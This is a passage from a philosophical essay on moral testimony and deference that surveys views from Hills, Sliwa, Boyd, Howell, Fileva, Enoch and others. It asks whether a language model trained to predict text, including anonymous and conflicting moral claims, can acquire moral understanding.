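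Hills could ask what Samir would do if the boyfriend were merely boring. If he can see that he would have much less reason to speak up, he already had most of the understanding he needed, and the adviser only settled a close decision. If he can't, he has learned which reasons were stronger without understanding why. In either case, the adviser's judgement helped only because Samir had already seen what was at stake. Sliwa holds a similar view. If someone who has never thought about disability hears only that a remark was "ableist", she may learn that it deserves some kind of moral criticism, but not what the criticism is. Sliwa concludes that moral testimony can extend the understanding people already have, but can't create it in people who have none.

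### People who understand more than they can say

Sliwa's other main objection is that the abilities Hills requires for moral understanding are too intellectual. Sliwa describes Julie, who is honest and kind and does the right thing because she responds to what matters in the situation. If you ask Julie to explain, she shrugs and says that helping is simply right, or at most that not helping would be unkind. She isn't good at abstract cases either, but Sliwa thinks she has deep moral understanding. Julie can even guide other people, by example or by asking a friend questions that make him notice something he had missed. Sliwa also argues that first-hand experience can deepen moral understanding without making anyone better at explaining.

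Hills could answer that "not helping would be unkind" is already an explanation, since she asks only that people give the right reason in their own words, however plain. If Julie can also tell when the same help would be patronising, she may have more of the six abilities than Sliwa credits her with. If she really can't give any reason, Hills can say that Julie reliably knows what to do but doesn't understand why it is right. This would do little harm to Hills's view, since Julie can still be admirable. But if Julie always responds to the right features of a situation, she doesn't seem to lack much that Ben could gain by learning to explain himself.

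The opposite case is more damaging. Sliwa mentions philosophers who reason very well about fairness and equality but fail to notice the gender inequality around them. All six of Hills's abilities start from something the person already has, such as an explanation, a reason or a verdict, and none involves noticing the reason in the first place. Someone might judge the case of Leo's missed appointment perfectly when he reads about it, yet never notice that his own neighbour is waiting for him. Since Hills is open to further abilities, she could add noticing reasons to her list.

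### Understanding what to do about it

Dishaw (2024) argues in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that understanding why a moral claim is true is only one kind of moral understanding. He imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a badly needed medicine and raise its price. The manager can explain that this would be wrong because he couldn't justify it to the people who would no longer be able to afford the medicine. But he doesn't see this as a reason not to do it. He thinks he should do whatever makes the most money, so he goes ahead.

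Dishaw thinks the manager doesn't understand how the wrongness of the plan bears on his decision, rather than understanding it and just not caring. Dishaw compares him with a second manager, who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but gives in to greed. The second manager fails only in motivation, whereas the first has also reached the wrong conclusion about what he should do.

A defender of Hills might reply that someone who sees no reason to avoid wrongdoing doesn't understand what "wrong" means, and so can't understand why raising the price is wrong. Dishaw answers that you can understand why something is so without fully understanding every concept involved. If Zoe became an ophthalmologist because the job pays well and helps people, Alice can understand why, even if she doesn't know that ophthalmologists are doctors. Similarly, wrongness gives people a reason not to act, but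 that isn't what makes the price rise wrong. This is a fair reply, though it's less obvious that someone could fail to see that wrongness gives such a reason and still mean by "wrong" what everyone else means.

People can also understand a situation fairly well and still reach the wrong verdict. Anna, a journalist in a case that Dishaw adapts from Sliwa, is about to leave for a conflict zone. If she tells her parents where she is going, they will lose sleep worrying, but she can't hide it without lying. She thinks it over and decides to lie. Suppose she should have told the truth. She can't understand why lying was right, because it wasn't, and she doesn't understand why honesty was right, because she doesn't believe it was. But she has plainly understood something about her choice.

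Hills could say that Anna understands why lying to her parents is *to some extent* wrong, even though she misjudges what to do overall. Dishaw doubts that this covers every case. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who was torn between joining the resistance and staying with his grieving mother. Dishaw imagines a version of him who never thinks that either choice is wrong to some extent. Each choice strikes him, in turn, as what he must do, and he ends up choosing wrongly. He still seems to have some understanding of his situation, because he is responding to things that matter. Dishaw admits that the example is somewhat artificial. He accepts that understanding why an act is wrong is also genuine moral understanding, so if he is right, Hills's account is incomplete but not mistaken.

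A bare verdict doesn't supply Dishaw's kind of understanding either. If a friend had told Anna to be honest with her parents, she would have had the right answer but no better grasp of how much their sleepless nights should count.

### What this means for a learner

A learner that had only memorised a thousand verdicts about broken promises wouldn't have Hills's six abilities, because it couldn't explain the verdicts or judge new cases. If it found a pattern in the verdicts and used that pattern to judge new cases, it would have gone beyond what anyone told it, but it would still need to be able to give the right reasons.

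The six abilities concern what a learner can do, regardless of how it learned. Hills also requires the learner to judge that the claim is true, and it is unsettled whether a language model judges anything. But if a model could explain why Nadia wronged Leo, and could tell when a phone call would or wouldn't have released her from her promise, it would not fail Hills's test merely because it had learned everything it knew about promises from text.

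## How testimony that carries reasons might convey understanding

People seldom give a moral verdict without giving a reason. If your friend sees you about to send a spiteful message, she will probably say that it would be wrong because it's cruel. Sliwa points out that if you believe your friend, you learn both that the act is wrong and why. Sliwa finds it puzzling that anyone who values moral understanding would tell you to avoid such a source. Textbooks and lectures may not be enough to make a student understand physics, but nobody concludes that students should avoid them.

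The comparison with textbooks could support a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that testimony gives people material they can use to reach understanding for themselves. Hills can accept this, since she thinks some people should develop their understanding by practising, perhaps with a virtuous person's advice. The strong claim is that being told the reason can itself give you understanding, just as being told the time gives you knowledge of it.

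In *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, Grimm (2019) defends a general version of the strong claim with everyday examples. In one, someone asks why you're late, you say "traffic", and she understands. Grimm thinks philosophers' habit of choosing hard subjects, such as quantum mechanics, has led them to believe that understanding is hard to pass on. But the person who hears "traffic" already knows how traffic jams delay cars. Someone who had never seen a road could learn that traffic made you late without understanding how.

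### Believing a reason without grasping it

Pessimists can reply that "it was cruel" is just another claim the hearer believes because someone said so. Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy whom Grimm quotes, made a similar point about mathematics. A schoolboy can know on good authority that certain steps prove a theorem without seeing how they do. In Andreas Mogensen's moral example, Danielle believes her friend that a war is unjust, and the friend also tells her why. If Danielle takes her friend's word for the reason too, she seems to depend on her friend as much as before.

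Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, describe someone who knows, on another person's authority, that solidarity with fellow union members supports going on strike now. He doesn't grasp why it supports a strike in this situation, given everything else that bears on the decision. Tobias Steinig objects that a speaker who gives reasons is arguing or teaching rather than testifying. Jones and Schroeter answer that "p is a reason for q" is a proposition like any other. If you can take a doctor's word that a treatment is the best one for a kind of cancer, you can take someone's word that solidarity is a reason to strike. They think the union member's inability to judge slightly different cases without asking again shows that he still depends on his source.

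Jones and Schroeter defend moral deference, but they agree with Hills that testimony can't transfer understanding. They disagree with her about whether someone can act for a reason he knows only through testimony.

An example may help show what the hearer still has to do. At an office party, Owen imitates his colleague Martin's stammer while Martin is in the room. Grace tells him afterwards that this was wrong because it was cruel. Owen trusts her and believes both the verdict and the reason.

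Owen may not yet see the *force* of the reason. He could accept that the imitation was cruel the way he might accept that a wine is corked, as a fault other people can detect. To see why cruelty matters here, he has to think about Martin, who can't help stammering, dreads being laughed at for it, and had to stand there while people laughed. Once Owen sees that, he no longer has to rely on Grace's testimony.

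Owen also has to see the limits of the reason. A month later, Martin writes a comic sketch about his own stammer and asks Owen to play him. If Owen knows only that imitating the stammer was cruel, he will probably refuse. If he understands what was wrong at the party, he can see that Martin's invitation makes this case different. He can also see that it would be cruel to mimic another colleague's limp, even though Grace never mentioned limps.

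Finally, he has to give the reason the right *weight* against others. A client tells Owen that he couldn't follow Martin's last presentation, and Martin is due to give another next week. Hearing this will hurt Martin, but he would want to know in time to prepare written notes. Owen might conclude that he should tell Martin soon and in private, so that the risk of hurting him affects how Owen speaks but not whether he does. Grace's remark about the party doesn't settle how to weigh these reasons.

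Grace could tell Owen what to do in each of these cases, and he might still have to ask her about the next one. But he might also understand the reason after her first sentence. The pessimist's argument shows that a person *can* believe a reason without grasping it, but not that this usually happens. Most adults know how it feels to be laughed at, so when they are told it was cruel to laugh at someone, they can often see why.

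### What the hearer already understands

In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Kenneth Boyd holds that grasping why a claim is true requires a mental representation of the claim, the reasons for it and how they support it. A hearer who already has such a representation for a closely related claim can fit a new claim into it. Boyd calls testimony *cooperative* when the hearer's existing beliefs and reasons play a significant part in explaining and justifying what she comes to know or understand. When they play only a small part, he calls it *predominantly deferential*. Despite the name, cooperative testimony doesn't require either person to try to cooperate, and the hearer need not consciously reason anything out.

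Boyd holds that deference comes in degrees. If you know nothing about the painter Frida Kahlo and someone tells you that she died in 1954, you depend almost entirely on the speaker, though you still have to understand the words. If you are a fan and hear that one of her paintings has just been discovered, you learn more from the news because you can relate it to what you know of her life and work.

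In one of Boyd's moral examples, a girl knows it's wrong to hit her sister because it hurts her, but has never thought about her brother's pain. She hits him to get a toy, and her mother tells her that this is just as wrong. In another, Sascha believes it's wrong to eat intelligent creatures but orders cuttlefish. His sister tells him he shouldn't eat them because they are really smart. Boyd thinks both hearers come to understand why the act is wrong, and that testimony is the source of their understanding. He adds that the mother couldn't convey in the same way why it's wrong for the girl to lie to her brother, because the girl's reasons are too far removed from lying.

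You might object that these hearers work out the answer themselves and that testimony only gives them something to reason from. Boyd replies by considering what would happen if they stopped trusting the speaker. A logic student is stuck on a proof, and her professor suggests assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. The student finds the proof and would still understand it if she later stopped trusting the professor, so the professor's remark was only a cause of her understanding. Boyd thinks the girl, however, would give up the belief about her brother if she stopped trusting her mother's moral advice, and would lose her understanding with it.

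But this test seems to count against Boyd. If the girl has grasped that hitting hurts her brother just as it hurts her sister, she should be able to keep her belief without her mother's authority. If she can't, it is doubtful that she grasped the reason. Sascha might well change his mind if he stopped trusting Audrey, but only because he had relied on her for a fact about cuttlefish, and pessimists never objected to that. Boyd rightly replies that Audrey also makes a moral claim, but Sascha would have understood just as well if she had said only that cuttlefish are smart. Boyd explains well why a prepared hearer can understand quickly, but he hasn't shown that the hearer's moral understanding rests on the speaker's authority.

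### Transmission and propagation

In *Moral Testimony: Transmission Versus Propagation* (2019), Hills distinguishes two methods of teaching. *Transmission* is classic learning from testimony and gives second-hand knowledge, while *propagation* gives first-hand knowledge. Owen's knowledge is second-hand if he simply takes Grace's word that he was cruel to Martin, but first-hand if her remark makes him see what he did, even though he wouldn't have noticed without her.

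Hills could therefore accept much of what Boyd says about the girl and her brother but call it propagation. They would still disagree about more than words, because Boyd's distinction depends on how much the hearer's existing beliefs and reasons contribute, while Hills's depends on whether the resulting knowledge is first-hand. For example, an experienced nurse who is too tired to think might know everything she needs to judge a hard case and still take a colleague's word for the answer.

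In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett warns against defining testimony so narrowly that it can't convey understanding. A speaker who explains something may draw comparisons and answer questions as well as state that p is true because of q, and a storyteller can get a hearer to share a perspective without asserting it. Hazlett thinks such exchanges count as testimony if the hearer accepts what he learns because he finds the speaker credible, may refer anyone who challenges it back to her, and may blame her if it turns out to be wrong. Hazlett argues that explanations sometimes meet these conditions.

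Hazlett sets moral understanding aside because it raises further questions, and his second condition is hard to apply to it. If Owen can only say "ask Grace" when someone asks him what was wrong with imitating Martin, he probably hasn't understood.

Hazlett also disputes Hills's claim that practice is how people acquire the abilities needed for understanding. His counterexample comes from the chef Jacques Pépin. If you lightly touch your index finger to your thumb and press the muscle beneath the thumb, it feels as firm as rare meat. If you use your middle finger instead, it feels like medium rare. Once you have heard this, you can test a steak correctly on your first try. This shows that you can gain an ability without practising it, but you have been pressing things and feeling how firm they are all your life. Similarly, Owen may need only one sentence from Grace because he has had years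 of practice at noticing when people are hurt.

### Advice that ends deliberation

Sliwa treats moral advice as a kind of testimony, while Hills distinguishes the two because a person who takes advice weighs it on its merits. Hills thinks that even a virtuous person will listen to advice and discuss hard cases, because she uses her moral understanding when she does. Such advice fits Hills's description of propagation, since the hearer may come to see the answer for herself.

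Sliwa replies that we often want advice so that we can stop deliberating. Tom and Sara, for example, stand to gain if it is fair to ask Tom's parents for more money towards the wedding, so the longer they think about their friend's answer, the more chance they have to talk themselves out of accepting it. In other cases further thought doesn't help. Sliwa describes a woman who wants to be polite but can't always tell whether an email she is writing is rude, so she asks a friend who can. If two emails look the same to her, thinking harder may not reveal the difference.

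Trusting ordinary testimony can also take some thought, even when you have only the speaker's word. Sliwa suggests asking "What makes you think so?" to check that the speaker has understood your question and isn't joking or drunk.

But scrutinising whether to believe an adviser is different from scrutinising the reasons for the advice. A patient who questions a doctor's recommendation of cyanide wants to know whether to believe him, and she can do that without knowing how the right medicine works. Someone who takes advice in Hills's way thinks about the moral reasons. Asking "What makes you think so?" can serve both purposes, because the answer may show that the adviser has thought about the problem and also give the hearer a reason to consider. Tom and Sara might be wise not to reconsider the matter. They could then do the right thing without fully understanding why it is right, which may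 be good enough for a wedding bill.

Sliwa also thinks relying on others can improve your own judgement. The woman who keeps asking about her emails might get better at recognising rudeness, much as a trainee learns to read X-rays by asking a supervisor about the unclear ones. If that is right, even bare verdicts can help someone towards understanding, as long as she hears enough of them and compares the cases. This is compatible with Hills's view, since comparing cases is a form of practice.

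### Reasons in a training corpus

A language model's training corpus contains reasons and examples as well as moral verdicts. It may include an essay on why mockery is cruel, a memoir by someone whose classmates laughed at his stammer, and a novel in which friends tease each other harmlessly. A person who read all three might learn when teasing becomes cruel without being given a rule.

But that person would start with some experience of being hurt or laughed at. Boyd's account likewise assumes a hearer who already understands something related to what she is told. A model typically begins pretraining with random parameter values, so it has no existing structure that the first explanations in its corpus could fit into. Training would have to build that structure from text before more text could extend it.

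Learning to predict text might encourage this, because a model that represented what makes mockery cruel could predict the next line of an unfamiliar story better than one that had learned only which words tend to appear near "stammer". But a model might also predict a great deal of text from such word patterns alone. Either model could write "because it was cruel" after an account of the office party. They would be more likely to give different answers if asked whether Owen should agree to play Martin in the sketch.

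## What deference is said to cost in virtue, feeling and autonomy

If Eleanor's only problem is that she doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, she can fix it by thinking about the reasons later. Other pessimists think deference has drawbacks that understanding doesn't remove. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. He is happy to follow his phone's directions round New York, but thinks something is wrong with using it to decide whether he should eat a steak.

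Howell thinks this would be so even if we knew the app was reliable, so the problem can't be that its users chose a bad adviser. He finds it just as odd to defer to your own past self on moral questions. If a man with amnesia learns what he used to think his wife's name was, he should believe it. But if he has also forgotten his values and learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems strange for him to adopt that belief, even though he has no reason to suspect his past self of lying.

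Howell uses a character named Urkel to argue that missing understanding is only part of the problem. Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly and can justify and explain his conclusions at length, but he has no moral intuitions. He asks Google Morals whether unnecessary pain is bad and whether one may hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, then works out the rest himself. Howell thinks Urkel lacks something that another character, Ursula, has. She is bad at giving reasons, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it.

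### Verdicts that stay isolated

In Howell's explanation, a virtue combines habits, feelings and beliefs. A generous person reliably gives, feels good about giving, and believes that she should. These also strengthen one another, which Howell calls *subjective integration*. A verdict from Google Morals supplies only the belief. If a critic tells you that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera, you may believe her and still have no wish to hear it. Similarly, a psychopath could learn from the app that causing suffering is wrong, and even act on this, without caring about anyone's suffering.

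The verdict may also have no connection to the person's other moral beliefs. Someone who knows only that abortion in the first three months is permissible may not know what to think about infanticide. He would notice an outright contradiction, but he might not notice that the only good reasons for his new belief count against some of his old ones. Howell thinks such a person is hard to trust because he will praise and blame people unpredictably.

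On this account, some kinds of deference are worse than others. If your parents ask whether they were good parents and you ask your priest whether to lie, he may weigh honesty against respect for parents, both of which you already value. Howell calls this *derivative* deference, and the answer will at least suit your other values and feelings. He is most troubled by *foundational* deference, in which you take on a value that doesn't derive from any you already had, as Urkel does.

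An obvious objection is that children defer constantly and many still grow up to be good. Howell answers that parents shape children mostly by encouraging and discouraging what they do, not by testimony. He adds that once a person's own feelings and reasons support a belief, she no longer holds it by deference. This answers the objection but weakens his conclusion, because he shows that it is bad for deferred beliefs to stay isolated from a person's feelings and reasons, but not that deference is a bad way to start.

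Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, objects that a method of moral judgment can fall short of perfect virtue without being inappropriate. People who judge by gut feeling, or who reason correctly but feel nothing, fall short of it, yet nobody tells them to stop making up their own minds. Howell can accept that falling short doesn't make a method inappropriate, because he claims only that the person who defers is less than ideal. He can also say that a gut feeling, unlike the app's answer, comes from the person's character.

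### Feelings that don't come on request

Fletcher focuses on moral sentiments such as anger, guilt and resentment. He thinks they are at least difficult to form on someone's word alone, because they feel deserved, respond to what a person seems to have done, and don't change at will. Similarly, if a food critic tells you that a dish you find disgusting is delicious, you will probably still find it disgusting.

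Suppose a woman knows all the relevant facts about the death penalty and thinks it permissible, then decides that it is wrong only because a friend says so. Fletcher finds it hard to imagine her feelings changing as quickly. If moral judgements consist of feelings, as some non-cognitivists think, she hasn't really changed her judgement. But Fletcher thinks some moral realists can use the same explanation. If judging an act wrong means believing that it merits resentment, she now believes that executions merit resentment but doesn't feel it.

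This explanation also covers cases outside morality. It is odd to call a painting beautiful because Ruth told you it was, or to let your doctor decide whether slightly better health would be worth more to you than athletic success. But it isn't odd to take her word that the Spanish "soñoliento" means sleepy, since nobody expects you to have feelings about that. *Internalism and pessimism* draws a similar conclusion from *motivational internalism*, the view that moral beliefs necessarily come with some motivation. It argues that testimony may transmit knowledge but can't warrant moral emotions. This supports a presumption against moral deference, though good reasons can override it.

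Fileva replies that we often accept moral judgements made without the ideal emotion. Someone may conclude that a calamity in a distant country is terrible without being distraught about it, and nobody thinks she should therefore withhold judgement. Fletcher himself mentions people who convince themselves that eating meat is wrong but can't blame those who do it. If missing feelings are a fault in Eleanor, they are also a fault in these people, who did their own thinking, so deference at most makes a mismatch between judgement and feeling more likely.

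### Whose judgement it is

Moral deference may be objectionable because the judgement is not your own. Fileva attributes to Julia Driver the view that such deference undermines autonomy, though Howell cites the same article for a different worry, about whether moral advisers are trustworthy. Fileva illustrates the idea with a soldier who obeys an order he thinks is wrong. He gives up some control over what he does but still judges for himself. He would have given up that judgement too if he had let his commander decide what he *believed* about the order.

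Howell doubts that deference takes away anyone's autonomy. A person can freely choose to defer, and she is still free to act on the answer or not. Fileva adds that choosing whom to trust is an indirect way of exercising autonomy. Anyone who thinks this isn't enough in ethics has to explain why it is enough when we ask a chemist about chemistry.

Andreas Mogensen appeals to authenticity instead, arguing that moral deference seems wrong because we want people to be true to themselves and we think of a person's moral outlook as central to who she is. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested this explanation in two studies with American participants. The first recruited 451 people. Some read that Eleanor became a vegetarian because she believed her friend, and others read that she thought the matter through and reached the same conclusion. On a five-point scale,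 participants rated their feelings about her at 2.86 on average if she deferred and 3.60 if she didn't. They rated whether she was being true to herself at 2.50 if she deferred and 3.82 if she didn't.

The second study, with about 900 people and a seven-point scale, added a version in which Eleanor asks how to cook meat and her friend recommends a searing pan. These were the average ratings:

| Question and rating | Eleanor defers | Eleanor looks into it herself |
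|---|---|---|
| Is eating meat wrong? Feelings about her | 4.11 | 4.81 |
| Is eating meat wrong? True to herself | 3.59 | 5.09 |
| How to cook meat? Feelings about her | 4.94 | 4.94 |
| How to cook meat? True to herself | 4.85 | 5.60 |

Participants also thought Eleanor was less true to herself when she deferred about cooking, but they didn't think worse of her for it. In the first study, after Brick controlled for participants' own views on eating meat, deferring lowered their feelings about Eleanor by 0.72 points. Ratings of authenticity statistically accounted for 0.53 points of that drop.

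This fits Mogensen's explanation but doesn't establish it. Brick measured both ratings but didn't vary authenticity separately, so participants may have called Eleanor untrue to herself because they already disapproved of her. The moral story also says that Eleanor asked her friend "rather than thinking further", while the cooking story doesn't, so some participants may have disliked her laziness rather than her deference.

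Even if Mogensen is right about why people object, they may be wrong to object. He doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives philosophical scrutiny, and so thinks his explanation helps optimists. Brick leaves this open because it depends on what people mean by authenticity. They might suspect Eleanor of passing off a friend's judgement as her own. That would be a fault, but she isn't guilty of it if she says openly that she is relying on her friend. Fileva rejects the authenticity account because moral demands easily override authenticity. The account therefore can't explain why we wouldn't defer systematically if that gave us the best chance of finding the moral truth.

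### Doing your part

Fileva thinks all these accounts fail because they look at the individual in isolation. People often rely on their own intuitions without understanding them. Many think different versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death would save several others, call for different answers, but they struggle to say why. Few philosophers object to this. Other people trust an argument that doesn't move them emotionally. Fileva concludes that we are bothered by relying on *other people's* understanding or feelings.

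Fileva's explanation is that we treat the search for moral truth as a shared task, which she calls *collective moral governance*. We expect every adult without a serious cognitive impairment to take part, much as we expect citizens to take part in politics. Each person should contribute intuitions as well as arguments, since an intuition that something is wrong may reveal a mistake nobody else has noticed. By contrast, we leave physics to physicists because we don't think it works better if everyone gives an opinion. Fileva accepts that some religious and traditional communities divide moral work differently, but she thinks widespread deference is risky. The authority might be selfish, and even a wise one can't see a complicated question from everyone's point of view.

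This account explains well why a community might discourage deference, but it explains less about Eleanor. She could tell everyone what she thinks about meat, listen to their replies, and still privately take her friend's word. The account also has trouble with Google Morals. If everyone knew that the app was always right, they wouldn't need to pool their judgements to find the truth, but Howell expects the unease to remain. Fileva could say that our attitudes developed in a world without such an app and wouldn't disappear as soon as one arrived.

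### Deferring once and deferring every time

Tom and Sara asked a friend one question about paying for their wedding, whereas Howell's character Gary asks Google Morals whenever he faces a moral issue, because he doesn't trust his own intuitions and lacks the patience for moral theory. Covaci (2019) suggests that the debate should turn to recurrent deference like Gary's. Even Gary can't defer about everything, since he has to recognise moral questions and decide that deferring is the right way to answer them.

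Some objections apply to a single act of deference. Tom and Sara may believe that it is fair to ask his parents for more money without feeling that it is, and their belief may not reflect their own sense of fairness. But one such belief does little harm. Howell's worries about incoherence and stunted character become serious only when someone has many isolated beliefs, or stops using the abilities that would connect them. Fileva is also mainly concerned with the habit of leaving moral reasoning to others, although she thinks even a single act of deference needs a reason.

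Autonomy also matters more over a lifetime. Fileva discusses Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted the wisdom of his employer, Lord Darlington, throughout his years of service. When Darlington turns out to have been misguided, Stevens reflects that he can't even say he made his own mistakes. If he had taken Darlington's advice only once, he would have little of this kind to regret. It is less clear whether authenticity also matters more over a lifetime. Brick's participants rated Eleanor lower after a single act of deference, but they knew nothing else about her and may have assumed she usually acted that way.

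### When thinking for yourself puts others at risk

David Enoch agrees that moral deference seems fishy but argues in *Moral Deference* that it is sometimes a duty. Other things being equal, he says, we must minimise the risk of acting wrongly. If deferring to a moral expert reduces that risk, we may be morally required to defer, and deferring may even be admirable. He attributes the fishiness to the feelings we expect to accompany moral judgements. We want people to respond to what makes an act wrong, such as the pain it causes, and not just to the fact that it is wrong.

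If your adviser gets 90% of moral questions right and you get 70%, as in the earlier example, you will disagree 34% of the time. She will be right and you wrong on 27% of all questions, so when you disagree, the chance that she is right is about 79%. Developing your character seems a poor reason to follow your own judgement anyway, since someone else may suffer for it. This argument assumes that you have good reason to think she is the better judge, which McGrath thinks is hard to establish.

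Howell can accept almost all of this. Like Crisp and Hills, he thinks other considerations can outweigh the value of not deferring, perhaps nearly always, without cancelling it. If you need a Phillips screwdriver and have only a flathead, you are right to use the flathead, though a Phillips would have been better. The ideal of not deferring still gives you a reason to think the question over later, and to work out your own answer when little is at stake.

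Pessimists can also reply by using Howell's distinction between deferring in action and deferring in belief. He might wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming any belief about whether it looks best. You could likewise follow your adviser to protect the person you might otherwise wrong, while keeping an open mind about whether the adviser is right. Enoch's duty concerns the risk of *doing* wrong, so it seems to require only that you defer in action. But if you think there is a 79% chance that your adviser is right, you can hardly avoid leaning towards her view.

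### A learner with no feelings or life of its own

Some of these objections apply more strongly to a language model than to Eleanor. Its basic values, if any, come from training, so any deference involved would be foundational on Howell's classification. If it also has no feelings, it resembles Urkel and lacks full virtue, however well it reasons. Howell also objects that beliefs formed by deference are isolated from one another and from feelings. But training on many related cases might connect a model's verdicts with one another, even if nothing connects them with feelings.

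Fletcher's account has different implications for a learner without feelings, depending on what moral judgement is. If moral judgement consists partly of feelings, the learner makes no moral judgements at all, which is worse than making them on a friend's word. If it is a belief about which feelings an act merits, the learner could have the belief but never the feeling. But it wouldn't have old feelings that conflict with a new belief, as the woman who changes her mind about the death penalty does.

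The autonomy and authenticity accounts are harder to apply to a model. Stevens could have used his own judgement, but a model has no moral judgement to hand over before training. It also doesn't choose its training text, so it lacks even the indirect autonomy of someone who picks an adviser. It has no earlier self to betray, and if training gave it stable values, being true to itself might mean acting on them.

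Fileva's duty to take part falls on members of a moral community, and it is doubtful that a model is one. Her concern would apply more naturally to the people who consult it, especially if many of them ask the same model. Enoch's argument might apply to the model with extra force. Howell agrees that a sociopath should often defer, presumably because a sociopath's own reactions are a poor guide. A learner with no moral reactions would have even less reason to insist on its own judgement. However, it has a duty to reduce the risk of acting wrongly only if it can act wrongly at all.

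## Anonymous, aggregated and conflicting moral claims in training text

Unlike Eleanor, who heard one verdict from one friend, a language model is trained on the moral claims of millions of writers, who contradict each other and are often anonymous. It isn't obvious that learning from such text counts as receiving testimony at all.

### Pretraining and an ordinary case of testimony

When Eleanor's friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, Eleanor knows who is speaking. The friend is making an assertion to her. Eleanor has some reason to trust her friend, who is usually reliable, and she accepts the claim. Pretraining differs on all four points, though some differences matter more than others.

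Some training text includes its author's name, but much of it comes from forum users writing under pseudonyms or from pages without a byline. People also learn from unsigned text, such as a guidebook entry or a notice on a station platform, so a missing name alone can't disqualify pretraining as a way of learning from testimony.

No one addresses the text to the model, either. A woman who overhears two doctors discussing a drug recall can still learn from them, but she has to recognise that they mean what they say. A training corpus mixes sincere moral claims with text that nobody offers as true, such as sarcasm, exam questions and villains' lines in novels. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, says that a text-trained model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". No speaker takes responsibility for what the model picks up, and the model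 doesn't trust a speaker as a normal hearer does.

*The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) gives the example of a new neighbour you have never met telling you that the main road is closed. A reductionist would want a positive reason to trust him, while a non-reductionist would ask only that you have no reason for doubt. A model at the start of pretraining fits neither theory well, because its values are random. It has no reason to trust anyone and couldn't recognise a reason for doubt in the text.

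The most important difference is that Eleanor comes to believe that eating meat is wrong, whereas a model in pretraining only has to predict that someone will write that it is.

### Why the best prediction is 0.7

Suppose 1,000 people on a forum answer the question "Is it wrong to read your partner's messages without asking?" with a single word. Of these, 700 write "wrong" and 300 write "fine". During pretraining, the algorithm penalises the model according to the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The usual penalty is *cross-entropy loss*, the average of the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gives probability q to "wrong" and 1 − q to "fine", its average loss on these replies is

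L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, and 0.76 if it gives "wrong" 0.9. At 0.99 it is 1.39, because each "fine" in the text then adds a large amount to the loss. If q is the probability of "wrong", the loss is lowest when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7 and a loss of 0.61. A model that put all its probability on "wrong" would have an infinite loss, even if reading your partner's messages really is wrong.

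The 0.7 is a forecast of what people will write, not 70% confidence that the act is wrong. The best prediction would be the same whether all 1,000 people had thought hard about the question or had answered at random with those odds. It also changes with the setting, so the model learns who says what, and when. On a forum for people who have caught their partners cheating, perhaps only 20% would write "wrong", and the best prediction there would be 0.2.

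Inferring "it is wrong" from "most people here say it is wrong" requires a further premise, that these people are probably right about it. A pollster can report the majority view without believing it. If developers set a model to print the most probable word every time, it will always answer "wrong" on a forum where most people say "wrong", and "fine" on one where most people say "fine".

Pretrained models seem to continue stories without favouring good behaviour. *Histoires Morales* (2025) reports a test of two models, Mistral and Croissant, that had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Each story could continue with a moral or an immoral action, and the models gave the moral action the higher likelihood in 49% to 57% of cases, depending on the model, the language and the scoring method. People in stories often behave badly, and a model has to predict this to be accurate, so the result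 doesn't show that the models approve of immoral acts.

Learning to predict text might favour the truth indirectly, because true claims are consistent with one another and errors aren't. Krestnikov (2026) tested a version of this idea with mathematics in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained small models on problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, but smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, just under half because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models did favour the correct solution over one false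 rule of a different kind.

Krestnikov's results come from tiny models trained on mathematics, so they may not hold for ethics or for larger models. But a widespread moral prejudice is more like a consistent false rule than a set of random errors. For example, writers who thought women unfit to vote usually thought them unfit to be judges and ministers too. If moral errors behave like the mathematical ones, training a model only to predict text would be least likely to remove the errors that whole societies share.

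### What a missing author takes away

An unsigned comment says that landlords who keep a deposit over a few scratches are thieves. You might give it more weight if you learned that the writer was a housing lawyer who had seen hundreds of such disputes, and less if you learned that the writer had lost a deposit that morning.

*Anonymity and Testimonial Warrant* (Matheson, 2004) draws on Alvin Goldman's work to list what people typically use to judge a speaker: how she behaves while speaking, how many others agree with her, her credentials, interests that might bias her, and her record on similar questions. Readers of the comment about landlords get almost none of this. Matheson thinks names matter only because they can lead to such information. A stranger's full name would help you less than knowing that she practises housing law.

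The surrounding text can supply some of the information that an anonymous claim lacks. Earlier posts under the same pseudonym may show that the author rents out three flats. Replies may point out a mistake she made, and the forum's topic may suggest who reads it and why. A model can use these clues because they help predict what the author will write next.

A model may not retain these clues along with the claims. Reynolds expects training to preserve general patterns more consistently than the identity of sources or the evidence against them, which is why a model may produce a correctly formatted citation to an article that doesn't exist. He is writing about factual claims, but the same should apply to moral ones. A model might remember that tenants often call this practice theft, but not which tenants said so or which of them later took it back.

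Anonymity does less harm when a claim comes with reasons. If the commenter argues that ordinary wear is part of what the rent pays for, you can assess the argument without knowing who made it. But some reasons depend on the speaker. The women in Peter's house could see sexism that he missed, partly because of how men had treated them. An anonymous post that begins "As a woman, I find that demeaning" requires the same kind of trust, but anyone could have written it.

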